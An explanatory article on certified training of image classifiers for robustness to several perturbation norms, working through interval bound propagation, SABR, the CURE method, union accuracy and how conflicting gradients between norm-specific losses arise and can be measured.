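# Conflicting gradients in training for robustness to several perturbation norms

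## What it means to be certified against several kinds of perturbation

A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when someone changes its input slightly. Neural networks that label images are not robust by default, and a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Certified training is one of many approaches to training networks that resist such changes. It aims to produce networks for which a computer program can prove that no small change alters the answer.

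A proof that a network is robust to small perturbations depends on how "small" is defined, and a network that is provably robust under one definition often fails under another. A network can be trained for several definitions at once by adding up their losses, which measure how badly it does and which training tries to lower. Gradient conflict occurs when a change to the network's weights that lowers one loss raises another. One proposed solution is gradient projection, which alters one weight update according to the direction of another.

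### Three norms and their balls

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers, and a norm measures its size. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. The inputs within a chosen radius, epsilon, of an image form a ball around it.

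*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduced CURE, a method of certified training for several norms. Its harder CIFAR-10 setting uses radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 1.0 for l1. None of these balls contains another. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 is at a corner of the l-infinity ball. Its Euclidean length is 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74, so it lies far outside the l2 ball. Conversely, a perturbation in the l2 ball can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the l-infinity limit. The l1 ball allows a single value to change by 1.0, from black to full brightness.

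*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the general condition under which neither ball contains the other. For p < q and inputs of d numbers, this happens when the l_p radius lies strictly between the l_q radius and d^(1/p − 1/q) times the l_q radius. The l2 and l-infinity balls here meet the condition because the l2 radius, 0.5, lies between 0.031 and 1.74.

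The balls overlap, but in one experiment nearly all the attacks found in one ball lay outside the other, which suggests that training against one kind of attack would not cover most of the other kind. Jiang and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the ball. With radius 0.1 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, all 9,984 l-infinity attacks landed outside the l2 ball, and 9,879 of the 9,984 l2 attacks landed outside the l-infinity ball.

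Guarantees in two norms carry over in part to a norm between them, and Croce and Hein worked out exactly how far. By their formulas, a guarantee on both the l1 and l-infinity balls at the CIFAR-10 radii implies an l2 guarantee with a radius of only about 0.036. If the network is linear throughout the region, the guarantee extends to the convex hull of the two balls, and the l2 radius rises to about 0.18. Both radii are below 0.5, so l2 robustness at 0.5 needs separate training.

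Croce and Hein used the convex-hull result to train networks that are provably robust in all three norms. Their training penalty pushes the decision boundaries, and the boundaries of the network's linear regions, away from the training images. Five years later, Jiang and colleagues presented CURE as the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms. It is the first only among methods that train on bounds propagated through the network layer by layer.

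### The worst case, from below and from above

Training for robustness is a problem with two nested parts. For each image x with correct label y, find the perturbed input x′ in the ball that makes the loss L largest; then choose the weights θ that make this worst loss small on average:

min over θ of the average, over (x, y), of [ max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x′), y) ]

Solving the inner maximization exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so every practical method approximates it. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and trains on the perturbed inputs it finds. The attack may miss the worst point, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training computes and minimizes an upper bound, which the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball.

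The gap between surviving an attack and being certified matters in practice. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an MNIST "eight" that survived 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts. An exhaustive search of the same ball then found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a "two".

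*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture at l-infinity radius 8/255. The adversarially trained network kept 41.99% accuracy under a strong suite of attacks, but the paper puts its certified accuracy at roughly zero. That estimate is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds each, so it shows that the verifier failed to prove robustness, not that the network is fragile. The network given certified training kept 36.69% accuracy under attack, and a verifier could prove 35.84%. It was less accurate on unperturbed images, however, at 53.69% against 73.55% for the adversarially trained network.

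### Interval bound propagation

The standard upper bound in certified training comes from interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces the input with a box (an interval for each number) and passes the box through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer with weights W and offset b turns a box with centre m and radius r into a box with centre Wm + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU, the usual nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

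A toy network has two inputs, centred at (0.6, 0.4), and each can vary by 0.1 in either direction. The first hidden unit computes x1 − x2, and the second computes x1 + x2 − 1. Their centres are 0.2 and 0, and both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the intervals are [0, 0.4] and [−0.2, 0.2]. After the ReLU they become [0, 0.4] and [0, 0.2]. The score of the right class is the first unit's output plus 0.1, and the score of the wrong class is the second unit's output. The right score therefore lies in [0.1, 0.5] and the wrong score in [0, 0.2].

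What decides the matter is the bound difference: the upper bound of the wrong class minus the lower bound of the right class. If it is negative for every wrong class, no point in the box can change the answer. Here it is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the proof fails. The IBP loss turns these differences into something training can reduce:

IBP loss = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes of exp(bound difference))

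For the toy network this is ln(1 + e^0.1), about 0.744.

In fact the toy network is robust. The wrong score reaches 0.2 only at inputs where the right score is 0.3, and the true largest difference is −0.1. The box bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same two inputs, so it pairs the worst case of one with the worst case of the other. Such slack accumulates over layers, yet IBP, the loosest of the common bounds, trains better networks than tighter bounds do, partly because tighter bounds produce harder optimisation problems. Gowal and colleagues also found that a network trained on the IBP loss adapts until the bound becomes fairly tight on that network. They had to start from radius zero and raise it slowly to keep training stable. Computing the bound takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network.

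### A smaller box, and a proof afterwards

IBP forces networks to be simpler than robustness requires, which lowers their accuracy. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a compromise named SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. SABR first runs a PGD attack in the full ball of radius ε. It then centres a much smaller box, of radius τ, on the point the attack found, shifting the centre just enough to keep the box inside the ball. Only the small box goes through the network, and the IBP formula turns the resulting bounds into a loss.

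In the toy example, suppose the attack finds the point (0.5, 0.5), where the difference is −0.1, and τ is 0.02. The centre moves to (0.52, 0.48). The first hidden unit now lies in [0, 0.08] and the second, after the ReLU, in [0, 0.04], so the bound difference is 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06.

| What the loss looks at | Difference, wrong minus right | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The unperturbed input | −0.30 | 0.554 |
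| The worst point in the ball | −0.10 | 0.644 |
| SABR's small box | −0.06 | 0.664 |
| IBP's full box | +0.10 | 0.744 |

SABR is plain IBP when τ equals ε, and it becomes adversarial training as τ shrinks to zero. Müller and colleagues prove that when most inputs to a ReLU are negative, as they are in trained networks, the average width of the output interval grows faster than linearly with the width of the input interval. Shrinking the box therefore narrows the output interval more than proportionally.

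SABR's gain over IBP depends on the radius. Melis and colleagues reproduce benchmark figures for CIFAR-10 in which IBP reaches 55.99% certified accuracy at l-infinity radius 2/255 and SABR reaches 63.61%. At 8/255, their certified accuracies are nearly equal, at 35.28% and 35.34%, but SABR is about four percentage points more accurate on unperturbed images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise conclude from a large tuning study that progress at larger radii has stalled. CURE builds on SABR and uses the same kind of loss for l2.

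SABR gives up soundness in exchange, because its loss bounds the worst case only inside the small box. If the attack puts that box in the wrong part of the ball, a damaging input may lie elsewhere in the ball even though the loss is low. A low SABR loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust over the whole ball. A separate program, called a verifier, has to prove that after training.

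Jiang and colleagues use alpha-beta-CROWN, which handles all three norms. It bounds each quantity above and below with linear functions instead of fixed intervals, which keeps some of the dependence that a box discards. If those bounds are not enough, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound. In the toy network, splitting on whether the second hidden unit is active proves that the right score stays above the wrong one, which the box could not prove. If the unit is active, the wrong score minus the right score is 2·x2 − 1.1, which is at most −0.1 because x2 never exceeds 0.5. If the unit is inactive, the wrong score is zero and the right score is at least 0.1, so the difference is again at most −0.1.

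A verifier may also run out of time; Kaulen and colleagues allow 1,000 seconds per image in their main experiments. Images that time out count as not certified, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's real robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Published figures in general may be too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, as Kaulen and colleagues note. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse for every method they tried.

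### Union accuracy

Robustness to several norms has to be summarized in a single score. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) distinguish the average of the error rates over the kinds of perturbation from the error rate against an adversary who picks, for each input, whichever kind causes an error. They argue that the second is the natural score for security. Its complement is union accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation in every norm. The share for which a verifier proves this in every norm is union certified accuracy, the main measure used to evaluate CURE.

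Union accuracy depends on which images pass in each norm as well as on how many. Suppose a verifier certifies six of ten test images in l-infinity and six in l2 for each of two models. For model A, images 1 to 6 pass in both norms, so its union certified accuracy is 60%. For model B, images 1 to 6 pass in l-infinity and images 5 to 10 pass in l2. Only images 5 and 6 pass in both, so its union certified accuracy is 20%, even though any average over the two norms is 60% for both models. Jiang and colleagues express the union error as the error in the weaker norm plus the share of inputs that are robust in that norm but fail in the other. Both models have 40% error in each norm, and the second term is zero for A and 40% for B.

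Networks trained for one norm have low certified accuracy against the union of l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, CURE's l-infinity baseline has 36.3% certified accuracy in l-infinity, 6.0% in l2 and 3.5% in the union. The l2 baseline reaches 56.5% in l2 but 0.0% in l-infinity, and therefore 0.0% in the union. Combining two such networks may not help, because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, an ensemble of two classifiers that each resist one kind of perturbation may resist neither.

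A union guarantee covers an attacker who chooses a perturbation from one ball or another, but it may not hold against an attacker who mixes scaled-down perturbations from each. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing gives the attacker no extra power against linear classifiers, and they found much the same for their CIFAR-10 networks.

### When two gradients conflict

Training for the union means lowering several losses with one set of weights. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Dividing it by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. Two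 losses are in gradient conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative.

Suppose a network has two weights, loss A has gradient (3, 1) and loss B has gradient (−2, 1). The inner product is −6 + 1 = −5, and the cosine similarity is −5/√50, about −0.71. Descending the gradient of A with a step size of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.01), which lowers A by about 0.10 and raises B by about 0.05. Descending the sum of the two gradients, (1, 2), with the same step size lowers A by about 0.05 and leaves B unchanged, so the total loss still falls. These figures hold for small steps at one setting of the weights. The gradients may no longer conflict a thousand steps later, and a conflict now does not rule out weights at which both losses are low.

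Robust training can involve two kinds of gradient conflict. Cross-norm conflict is between the robust losses of two norms, such as l2 and l-infinity. Clean-robust conflict is between a robust loss and the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. CURE's projection step acts on clean-robust conflict, although one would expect it to act on cross-norm conflict, since the trade-off between norms is what motivates training for several of them. The step compares the weight change from an epoch of ordinary training with the weight change from an epoch of certified training. The idea comes from RAMP, a method of adversarial training for several norms that Jiang and Singh published in 2024, which also compares ordinary and robust training.

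## Why the losses for different norms push the weights in opposite directions

The losses for different norms can conflict because of the data. A feature that perturbations small in one norm cannot alter may be easy to overwrite with perturbations small in another, so the two losses favour different features. The losses can also conflict because of how training computes them, since the bounds for one norm may be much looser than those for another. Studying a task simple enough for a proof isolates the effect of the data.

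### A task on which no classifier resists both norms

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that robustness to small l-infinity perturbations and robustness to small l1 perturbations can exclude each other. Their task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x0 equals y with probability p0, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x1 to xd are independent normal random numbers with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

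The sum of the weak features carries a lot of information about the label, even though each one carries little. For example, with α = 2, d = 100 and p0 = 0.95, η is 0.2. A classifier that takes the sign of the weak features' sum is then right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

An l-infinity attacker with radius 2η = 0.4 can shift every weak feature by 0.4 towards the wrong label. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have under the other label, and the accuracy of the classifier that sums them drops to 2.3%. The same attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, because a change of 0.4 is too small to turn 1 into a negative number. An l1 attacker with radius 2 can use its whole budget on the strong feature and turn 1 into −1. Doing this to every input cuts the accuracy of the strong-feature classifier to 5%. If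 the l1 attacker uses its budget on the weak features instead, it moves their sum, which averages 20, by only 2, and the classifier that uses the sum is still 96.4% accurate.

The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine the two sorts of feature. For an l-infinity radius of 2η and an l1 radius of 2, the average of the two error rates is at least one half. A classifier that always outputs +1 matches this bound. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

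The proof compares two attacks. The first shifts the weak features of an input with label +1 by −2η, so the input has the strong feature of a +1 input and the weak features of a −1 input. The second flips the sign of the strong feature of an input with label −1, which produces the same distribution. A classifier therefore cannot tell which attack produced its input, although the correct label is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Labeling more of these inputs +1 raises accuracy against the first attack and lowers it against the second by the same amount. The same argument applies with the labels swapped, so the accuracies against the two attacks add up to 1. Better attacks within the same balls can only lower these accuracies.

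Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, meaning norms l_p and l_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The extension does not cover l2 with l-infinity, the pair that CURE trains on, because the l2 norm is its own dual. The argument still works for that pair because changing a single number by 2 has size 2 in every norm, so the change fits in an l2 ball of radius 2. With α = 4 and d = 100, a classifier that sums the weak features keeps 97.7% accuracy against any l2 perturbation of size 2, and one that uses the strong feature keeps 95% against l-infinity perturbations of size 0.8. No classifier has both kinds of robustness, although each is attainable alone.

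The conflict is less extreme on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255 and l1 attacks of radius 2000/255 (about 7.8). The network trained only on l1 attacks still withstood l-infinity attacks on 53.4% of test images, which could not happen if the two kinds of robustness excluded each other. Networks trained against only one attack reached 71.0% against l-infinity and 66.2% against l1, so a network with no trade-off could reach 66.2% against the union of the two attacks. The best network trained on both attacks reached 61.1%. Its training accuracy was 100%, so weights that satisfied both objectives on the training images evidently existed, and the shortfall appeared on new images.

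Networks can learn features that suit only one norm. On MNIST, the l-infinity network in the same study learned first-layer filters that respond only when a pixel value passes a threshold of about 0.3, the radius it was trained for. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an l-infinity attack cannot activate the filters at those pixels. An l1 or l2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, and the network's accuracy against the union of the three norms was 6.8%.

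### The conflict in a linear classifier

A linear classifier shows how such data produce opposing gradients. Its worst case has an exact formula, so the conflict does not come from loose bounds. Suppose an input of class +1 has one strong feature of value 1 and 100 weak features of value 0.1, and an input of class −1 has the negatives of these values. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to get a score. The margin is the score times the label, and the classifier is certified on a ball if the margin is positive everywhere in it.

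An l-infinity attacker moves every feature by the full radius, so the margin falls by the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. An l1 attacker does most damage by spending everything on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the margin falls by the radius times that weight. Let the strong weight be a and every weak weight b, with a larger than b and both positive. For an l-infinity radius of 0.2 and an l1 radius of 2, the worst-case margins are:

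l-infinity margin = a + 10b − 0.2(a + 100b) = 0.8a − 10b

l1 margin = a + 10b − 2a = 10b − a

At a = 1 and b = 0.1, the l-infinity margin is −0.2 and the l1 margin is 0, so the classifier is certified in neither norm. The gradient of the l-infinity margin with respect to the 101 weights has a first entry of 0.8 and 100 entries of −0.1. The gradient of the l1 margin has a first entry of −1 and 100 entries of 0.1. Their inner product is −0.8 − 1 = −1.8 and their lengths are about 1.28 and 1.41, so their cosine similarity is about −0.99. Each loss falls as its margin rises, so the loss gradients have the opposite signs to the margin gradients and the same cosine similarity. The classifier has to rely more on the strong feature to raise the l-infinity margin and less on it to raise the l1 margin.

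No choice of weights certifies robustness under both norms, because the l-infinity margin is positive only if a is more than 12.5 times b, and the l1 margin is positive only if a is less than 10 times b. Making the weak weights unequal or some of them negative does not help, because the two formulas then become upper limits on the margins, with b as the average absolute value of the weak weights.

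A nonlinear classifier would fail too. The point whose strong feature is 1 and whose weak features are all −0.1 lies within 0.2 of the class +1 input in l-infinity and within 2 of the class −1 input in l1. A classifier robust to both perturbations would have to give this point both labels. This argument is Tramèr and Boneh's proof with the randomness removed.

Training on the sum of the two losses makes almost no progress here. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the two gradients have lengths of about 0.70 and 0.71, but their sum has a length of only about 0.08. A gradient descent step on the summed loss shrinks all the weights, and that loss is lowest when every weight is zero and the classifier has no preference between the classes. No rule for combining the gradients, including PCGrad's removal of the opposing parts, can solve this problem, because no weights make the classifier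 robust to both kinds of perturbation.

A strongly negative cosine does not by itself show that two norms are incompatible, because a nearly identical cosine can occur when a solution exists. If the l1 radius is 1.5, the l1 margin becomes 10b − 0.5a, which is positive when a < 20b, so any a between 12.5b and 20b certifies robustness in both norms. At a = 1 and b = 0.1, the cosine is still about −0.98, but gradient descent on the sum of the losses raises the strong weight and lowers the weak ones, which moves the classifier towards that range.

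The same pattern holds for linear classifiers in general. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) draws on a theorem about support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier. Under mild conditions, training against worst-case changes in one norm is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the weights in the dual norm. For l-infinity attacks, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero. For l1 attacks, it is the largest absolute weight, which evens the weights out. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, where an attacker prefers to change few features, the classifier penalized on its largest absolute weight lost performance most slowly as the number of changed features grew.

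For l2 attacks the penalty is the Euclidean length of the weights, which favours neither sparse weights nor evenly spread ones. In the example above, with an l2 radius of 0.5, the gradients of the l2 and l-infinity margins have a cosine of only about −0.11 at a = 1 and b = 0.1. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 certifies robustness to both attacks, with margins of 0.5 for l2 and 0.8 for l-infinity. The l2 and l-infinity losses can conflict, but on these data they do so far less than the l1 and l-infinity losses.

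### What the bounds add in a network

A network has no such exact formula, so certified training relies on bounds. IBP turns a radius r into |W|r at each linear layer, so the l-infinity loss penalizes the absolute weights of every layer, which is a harsher penalty than l-infinity robustness requires. Suppose two hidden units compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the output adds them to give 2·x1. If each input can vary by 0.1, the output can vary by 0.2. IBP gives each hidden unit a radius of 0.2 and the output a radius of 0.4. The extra 0.2 comes from the weights on x2, which IBP penalizes even though the output does not depend on x2.

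Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out how strong this extra penalty is. For a network of linear layers, the smallest correct output box has a radius given by the absolute value of the product of the weight matrices. IBP uses the product of the absolute values, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. With two layers, IBP is exact only if, for every input-output pair, all paths through the hidden units contribute with the same sign. If IBP is exact for a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 input-output signs can be chosen freely.

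Mao and colleagues also measured tightness, the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius, in trained networks. Full IBP training brought it close to 1. Methods that propagate smaller boxes, such as SABR, raised it less, and tightness depended more on the size of the propagated box than on the radius of the perturbations the network was meant to resist. Training without IBP barely raised it. So the strength of this pressure on the weights depends largely on the size of the propagated box, which is a training setting, rather than on the norm.

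Müller and colleagues found further signs that the pressure is stronger than necessary. When they replaced IBP with tighter bounds, the robust loss of a SABR-trained network fell substantially, but that of an IBP-trained network did not fall at all, because IBP training had already shaped the network to suit boxes so thoroughly that there was no looseness left for a better bound to remove. The SABR network was provably robust with less regularization.

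CURE's l2 loss puts much less of this pressure on the weights than its l-infinity loss. Jiang and colleagues describe it in an appendix as an l2 attack, truncated to an l-infinity ball, followed by IBP on a small box around the result. Their formula, read literally, searches an l-infinity ball with a radius of almost 0.5, whose corners have an l2 length of about 28. The accompanying algorithm does something more sensible. At the larger CIFAR-10 radii it works as follows:

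1. Start from a random point near the image.
2. Take a step along the gradient of the classification loss, and rescale the whole perturbation to an l2 length of 0.5.
3. Clip each value to within 0.5 of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1, then repeat from step 2.
4. Centre a box on the final point, with a half-width of 0.00001 times 0.5, or 0.000005, and compute the IBP loss on that box.

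The truncation in step 3 does almost nothing beyond keeping the pixel values valid, because a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.5 cannot change any single value by more than 0.5. The box in step 4 is tiny, with a half-width less than 1/700 of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The l-infinity loss uses a ratio of 0.7 and a radius of 8/255, so its box has a half-width of about 0.022, which is about 4,400 times larger.

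On this description, the l2 loss is close to l2 adversarial training, because SABR becomes adversarial training as its box shrinks to zero. One of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons counts against that reading. At l2 radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a verifier certified about 57% of images for the network trained with the small box and 10.2% for one trained with PGD. At radius 0.25, the figures were 71.2% and 23.3%. The small box may not explain the whole gap, because the CURE recipe also includes a special weight initialization, a warm-up regularizer and a penalty on absolute weights, and the PGD network may have lacked some of these.

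The tiny box may still matter because its width can grow as it passes through the network. If the absolute weights into every unit add up to 10, each layer can multiply the half-width by 10, so seven layers can turn a half-width of 0.000005 into 50. A box that is negligible at the input could therefore still discourage very large absolute weights. If so, both of CURE's losses penalize absolute weights, but the l-infinity loss penalizes them much more strongly because its box is much wider.

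Part of the conflict between CURE's two losses may therefore come from how it computes the bounds, not from the norms. The l-infinity loss pushes the network towards small absolute weights and few cancelling paths, which lowers accuracy. The l2 loss mostly pushes it towards correct answers at the attacked points, which may require weights that the l-infinity loss shrinks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that propagating a box instead of the true l2 ball makes the bounds looser.

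### What single-norm training achieves

Jiang and colleagues trained baseline networks for one norm at a time, and their results show how much robustness carries over from one norm to the other. All figures except the radii are percentages, and the last three columns give certified accuracy.

| Data and radii (l-infinity, l2, l1) | Trained for | Accuracy on unperturbed images | l-infinity | l2 | Union |
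|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) | l-infinity | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| | l2 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | l-infinity | 79.2 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 60.3 |
| | l2 | 82.1 | 5.8 | 71.4 | 5.8 |
| MNIST (0.3, 1.0, 2.0) | l-infinity | 98.7 | 92.1 | 69.6 | 38.5 |
| | l2 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |

At the larger CIFAR-10 radii, where neither network has much certified accuracy in the other's norm, the two also differ sharply in accuracy on unperturbed images. The l2 network is certified in l2 on 56.5% of images, while the l-infinity network correctly classifies only 51.8% even without perturbation. One would expect this if the l-infinity loss regularizes the weights far more heavily than the l2 loss.

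At the smaller radii, only the network trained for l2 does poorly in the other norm. It has 5.8% certified accuracy in l-infinity, whereas the l-infinity network has 67.3% in l2, only about four points below the l2 network. The l-infinity network's union accuracy equals its l-infinity accuracy, so every image certified in l-infinity was also certified in the other norms. The l-infinity box here has a half-width of about 0.0008, roughly a twenty-eighth of its size at the larger radii, while the l-infinity radius is a quarter as large. Either change could weaken the conflict, and these results cannot separate their effects.

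The losses for two norms conflict when a training step that improves robustness in one norm reduces it in the other. A failure of robustness to carry over from one norm to another does not establish such a conflict. A network trained only for l2 robustness may fail in l-infinity simply because its training never rewarded l-infinity robustness.

The 0.0% figures may understate robustness, because a verifier can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Croce and Hein note that bounding methods work well mainly when most units keep the same sign throughout the ball. A network trained with almost no pressure to keep its absolute weights small may have too many units that change sign for a proof to finish, even if no perturbation in the ball changes its answer.

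Adversarially trained networks can have a large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training, reports CIFAR-10 networks with roughly 0% certified accuracy that still classified 72.4% of images correctly under a strong suite of l-infinity attacks at radius 2/255. As in Melis and colleagues' comparison, the 0% is an estimate from ten images.

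Croce and Hein's results are closer to the case of CURE's l2 network because they include a network given certified training for l2 alone. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2/255 for l-infinity, 0.1 for l2 and 2 for l1, this network withstood attacks in all three norms on 46.0% of 1,000 test images, but its union certified accuracy was 0%. The network they trained for all norms together had a union certified accuracy of 35.4%, even though it withstood the attacks on fewer images (36.2%).

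The 0.0% may likewise understate how robust CURE's l2 network is in l-infinity, and a strong l-infinity attack would show by how much. The network is unlikely to be very robust, though, because the l-infinity ball at 8/255 reaches an l2 distance of 1.74, far beyond the radius of 0.5 it was trained for. The l-infinity network's 6.0% in l2 is more likely to reflect real fragility, because heavy IBP regularization makes networks easier to verify. But that is inferred from l-infinity results, and the l2 case could differ.

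Robustness to one norm also carries over poorly to others when it is measured with attacks alone. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, against attacks in several norms. Accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst norm than in l-infinity, and the models trained for l-infinity were weakest against l1 attacks. Loose bounds cannot explain these drops, because the tests did not use a verifier.

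### Four causes of opposing gradients

When the gradients of an l-infinity loss and an l2 loss have a negative inner product during training, the reason may be true incompatibility, loose bounds, unequal gradient sizes or sampling noise. Changing how the gradients are combined can help with only some of these.

The losses are incompatible if no weights make both low. In the linear example, this happens because a ball around one class overlaps a ball around the other. Photographs at CURE's radii probably don't have this problem. People can usually recognize an image after either kind of perturbation, which suggests that some classifier resists both. But a particular seven-layer network may be too small to represent such a classifier, or may fail to learn it from 50,000 images. In that case, the only remedies are smaller radii, a different network or more data. If the losses are incompatible,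 a better way of combining gradients can at most change which norm the network is less robust to.

Loose bounds cause conflict when the computed losses are incompatible but the true worst-case losses are not. One can test for this by holding a network's weights fixed and recomputing the l-infinity gradient with a much smaller box. If the inner product of the gradients is no longer negative, the wide box caused the conflict. A tighter bound or a smaller box would then fix the problem more directly than projection, though tighter bounds can make training harder and smaller boxes can miss the worst point.

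When the gradients of two losses have a negative inner product, their relative sizes determine how much the losses interfere, though not the sign of the inner product. Suppose loss A has gradient (10, 0) and loss B has gradient (−0.2, 1). The cosine is only about −0.2, but descending the summed gradient, (9.8, 1), raises B, because its inner product with B's gradient is −1.96 + 1 = −0.96. If A's gradient were (1, 0), descending the sum would lower both losses. In general, when the cosine is negative, a small gradient descent step on the summed loss raises the loss with the shorter gradient if the ratio of the longer gradient's length to the shorter's is more than 1 divided by the absolute cosine, which is 5 at a cosine of −0.2.

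Robust losses can easily have gradients of very different sizes. For two classes, the gradient of the IBP loss is the gradient of the bound difference multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.88 when the bound difference is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2, so an image far from certified gets about seven times the weight of one that is comfortably certified. Wide boxes leave more images uncertified, and this alone can make the loss computed on them dominate the sum. Reweighting the losses corrects this without any projection.

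Sampling noise can make two losses appear to conflict when they do not, because each training step estimates their gradients from a small batch (128 images in CURE's CIFAR-10 runs). Suppose the gradients over the whole training set are (1, 0) and (0.2, 1), so their inner product is 0.2. If a batch gives (−0.3, 1) for the second gradient and leaves the first unchanged, the inner product becomes −0.3. Averaging over more images removes this false conflict. Computing both losses on the same images also helps, since an unusual batch then tends to shift both gradients in similar ways.

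A drop in robustness after training can also be misleading evidence of conflict between norms. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuned it for three epochs on one type of attack after another, and measured how accuracy against each type changed. Fine-tuning on pixel attacks lowered accuracy against pixel attacks. Conflict between perturbation types cannot explain that result, and the paper suggests that the starting weights were far from a stable region for that loss. If brief training improves l2 robustness and harms l-infinity robustness, the cause could likewise be unstable training rather than opposition between the norms.

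## How to measure a conflict between gradients

A researcher can use the losses that training already uses to compute directly whether the gradients for two norms oppose each other. Accuracy tables can suggest that the norms compete, but not whether their gradients are opposed.

### Two gradients at the same weights

For the l-infinity and l2 losses of a method like CURE, the measurement could go as follows:

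1. Save the network's weights at some point in training and hold them fixed.
2. Draw a batch of images, compute the l-infinity loss on it and record the gradient. Then do the same for the l2 loss on the same images.
3. For each layer, record the lengths of the two gradients and the cosine between them. Record the same numbers for the whole network.
4. Draw a second batch and compute the cosine between the l-infinity gradients of the two batches. Do the same for l2.
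5. Repeat over a few hundred batches, and at several points in training.

Both gradients have to be computed at the same weights, because comparing the l-infinity gradient of one network with the l2 gradient of another does not show whether a single step can lower both losses. Step 5 matters because certified training usually raises the radius gradually, which changes the losses during training. Adding the gradient of the ordinary loss in step 2 also gives the cosine between the clean and robust gradients with little extra computation.

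Conflict should be measured separately in each layer, because the inner product over the whole network can be positive even when the gradients conflict in one layer. Suppose the two gradients are (3, 1) and (2, 0) in the first layer, and (1, 0) and (−1, 1) in the second. The inner products are 6 and −1. The cosine for the whole network is about 0.62, which suggests agreement, but the cosine for the second layer is about −0.71.

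To check the result, one can take a very small step against one gradient and recompute the other loss on the same images. That loss should change by about minus the step size times the inner product. If it doesn't, the step was too long, the attack found a different point, or the code has an error.

### How much of a cosine is noise

The sign of the cosine between two gradients means little by itself, because unrelated gradients have a negative cosine about half the time. The cosine of two random directions in n dimensions is a sum of n products, each about 1/n in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of them cancel, leaving a total about 1/√n in size, or 0.001 for a layer with a million weights. Two unrelated losses would therefore be expected to "conflict on half of all batches."

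A cosine of −0.001 has little practical effect. If the two gradients have equal lengths, a small gradient descent step on the first loss raises the second by a thousandth of the amount that the same size step on the second would lower it.

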